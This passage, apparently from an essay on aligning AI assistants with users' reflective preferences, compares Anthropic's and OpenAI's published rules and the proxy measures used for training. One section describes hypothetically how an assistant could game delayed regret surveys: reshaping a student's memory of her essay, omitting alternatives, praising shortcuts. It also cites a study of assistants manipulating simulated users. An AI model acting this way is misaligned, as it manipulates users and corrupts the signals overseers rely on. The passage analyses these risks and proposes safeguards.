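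Anthropic's constitution goes furthest in this direction. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also tells Claude to consider the final goals behind a person's immediate request, respect their right to make their own decisions, and give weight to their long-term wellbeing. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it adds something to their lives, as a trusted friend does, and not out of compulsion.

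The document also warns Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. For the student, these instructions are in tension. If she has said she wants to write better, she might not, on reflection, endorse her reliance on finished essays, but the choice is still hers. The instructions could reasonably mean that Claude should remind her of her goal and then write the essay if she insists, or that it should offer an outline first and see whether she takes it. Careful people could therefore follow the same paragraph and train assistants that behave differently.

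OpenAI's published aims overlap with these. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions, work to understand their goals, and give critical feedback when it is needed. OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) say the new version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That should help when a request rests on a factual mistake, which is where appealing to what users would endorse on reflection is least controversial.

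OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the models in OpenAI's products do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document's ideals. The career chatbot gives some idea of which rules models are likely to break. It mostly kept to a limit of two sentences per reply, which is easy to check, but the instruction to challenge people made no visible difference. The chatbot used an older model that got its instructions at the time of use, and training on a standard may work better. Still, advice to care about someone's deeper goals is much more like "be gently challenging" than like a length limit, so models may be more likely to fail at it.

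Nepal and colleagues recommend rewriting vague rules as checkable ones, such as allowing at most one affirming phrase per reply or having a second model raise one counterpoint per session. This would make failures visible, but a countable rule is still a proxy, and an assistant could satisfy it with a feeble counterpoint. Following a rule can also cause a failure, as when the chatbot demanded a decision at each step because its script told it to get one.

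A standard could also improve the human ratings that companies already collect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that current methods confuse whether an answer meets a particular norm with whether the rater prefers it all things considered. A writing teacher might prefer the finished essay for its quality and still say that it fails as tutoring. Asking her only whether it works as tutoring gives the developer a clearer answer to a narrower question, though someone still has to decide that tutoring was what the student needed.

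### Can an assistant game a person's reflection?

Suppose a company trains an assistant to reduce the regret users report in a later survey, and the share reporting regret falls from 10% to 5%. The survey result would be the same whether the assistant had given better help to half of the users who would have been unhappy or had persuaded them that they had nothing to regret.

An assistant that talks to users between helping them and the survey has many chances to influence their answers. In December, it could tell the student how much "we" developed her argument in October, and she might come to remember the essay as mostly her own. It could avoid mentioning that it also offers coaching, so that she doesn't regret missing that alternative. It could praise her for being practical each time she took the shortcut, until she wanted to be practical. The assistant doesn't need to plan any of this,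 because training can reinforce such behavior if it happens to precede better survey answers. In the study by Williams and colleagues, assistants learned through training to manipulate simulated users in much the same way.

Gaming users' reflective judgment is worse in one respect than gaming their immediate approval, because the effect on the user has to last longer. Flattery can win a thumbs-up even if its effect wears off by morning. An assistant that lowers the regret users report after three months without helping them has to change what they remember or value for those three months. Waiting longer to ask users therefore filters out passing flattery, but it rewards any influence that lasts.

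The pressure toward such influence is probably weak for now. A single answer in December doesn't show which of a hundred earlier replies influenced it, so training on it teaches an assistant little about how to manipulate people or how to help them. This would change if the company trained a model to predict regret from each conversation and used it to score every reply. Training the assistant hard against an imperfect predictor would bring back the overoptimization that affects ordinary preference models. None of the trials described here trained an assistant on real people's delayed answers, so we don't know how serious the problem would be.

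Some precautions are easy to take. The company can have someone other than the assistant ask the questions, in wording fixed before training began. It can show the student her September goal in her own words, and ask what she has written alone this term before asking how she feels about it. It can also keep the assistant from knowing when a survey is due. These steps would make it harder to distort her memory and her account of her goals, but they wouldn't help if the assistant had changed what she cares about.

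### Comparing the proxies

The table gives rough judgments, since few of these methods have been through any real test as training signals.

| Proxy | Delay | Cost | Privacy | Likely bias | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated results | None for the user | Low once a good simulator exists | Little exposure | The simulator's errors | Pleasing the simulated evaluator |
| Ratings after real results | Minutes to months | Moderate | Reveals what people did | Missed opportunities stay hidden | Changing what counts as a good result |
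| Delayed questions about regret | Months or years | High | Links old conversations to later life | Unhappy users may not reply | Shaping memory and regret |
| Progress on stated goals | Weeks to months | Moderate | Reveals personal plans | Vague, outdated or admirable-sounding goals | Steering people to easy goals |
| Chosen mode | None | Low | Little exposure | Default settings and passing moods | Nudging people toward the mode that is easiest to satisfy |
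| Values from interviews | One interview beforehand | Moderate | Reveals deeply held values | Who takes part and how the chatbot words the cards | Leading questions |
| Written standard | None | Low | Little exposure | The writers' own values | Appearing to meet the standard |

The quick methods mostly rely on someone's guess about what people will endorse, while the slow ones involve asking people directly but produce too little data to score each reply. A company could therefore train on ratings that take the user's chosen mode and stated goal into account, then use regret and progress measured later to decide which finished version to release. Choosing among a few versions, as in A/B tests, optimizes a measure much less strongly than training does.

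It would also help to keep at least one outcome out of both steps. For students like her, that could be the unaided end-of-term writing from the trial proposed earlier, marked by teachers who don't know which assistant each student used. If regret fell from one version to the next but that writing got no better, the company would have reason to suspect it had only improved how students felt about their writing.
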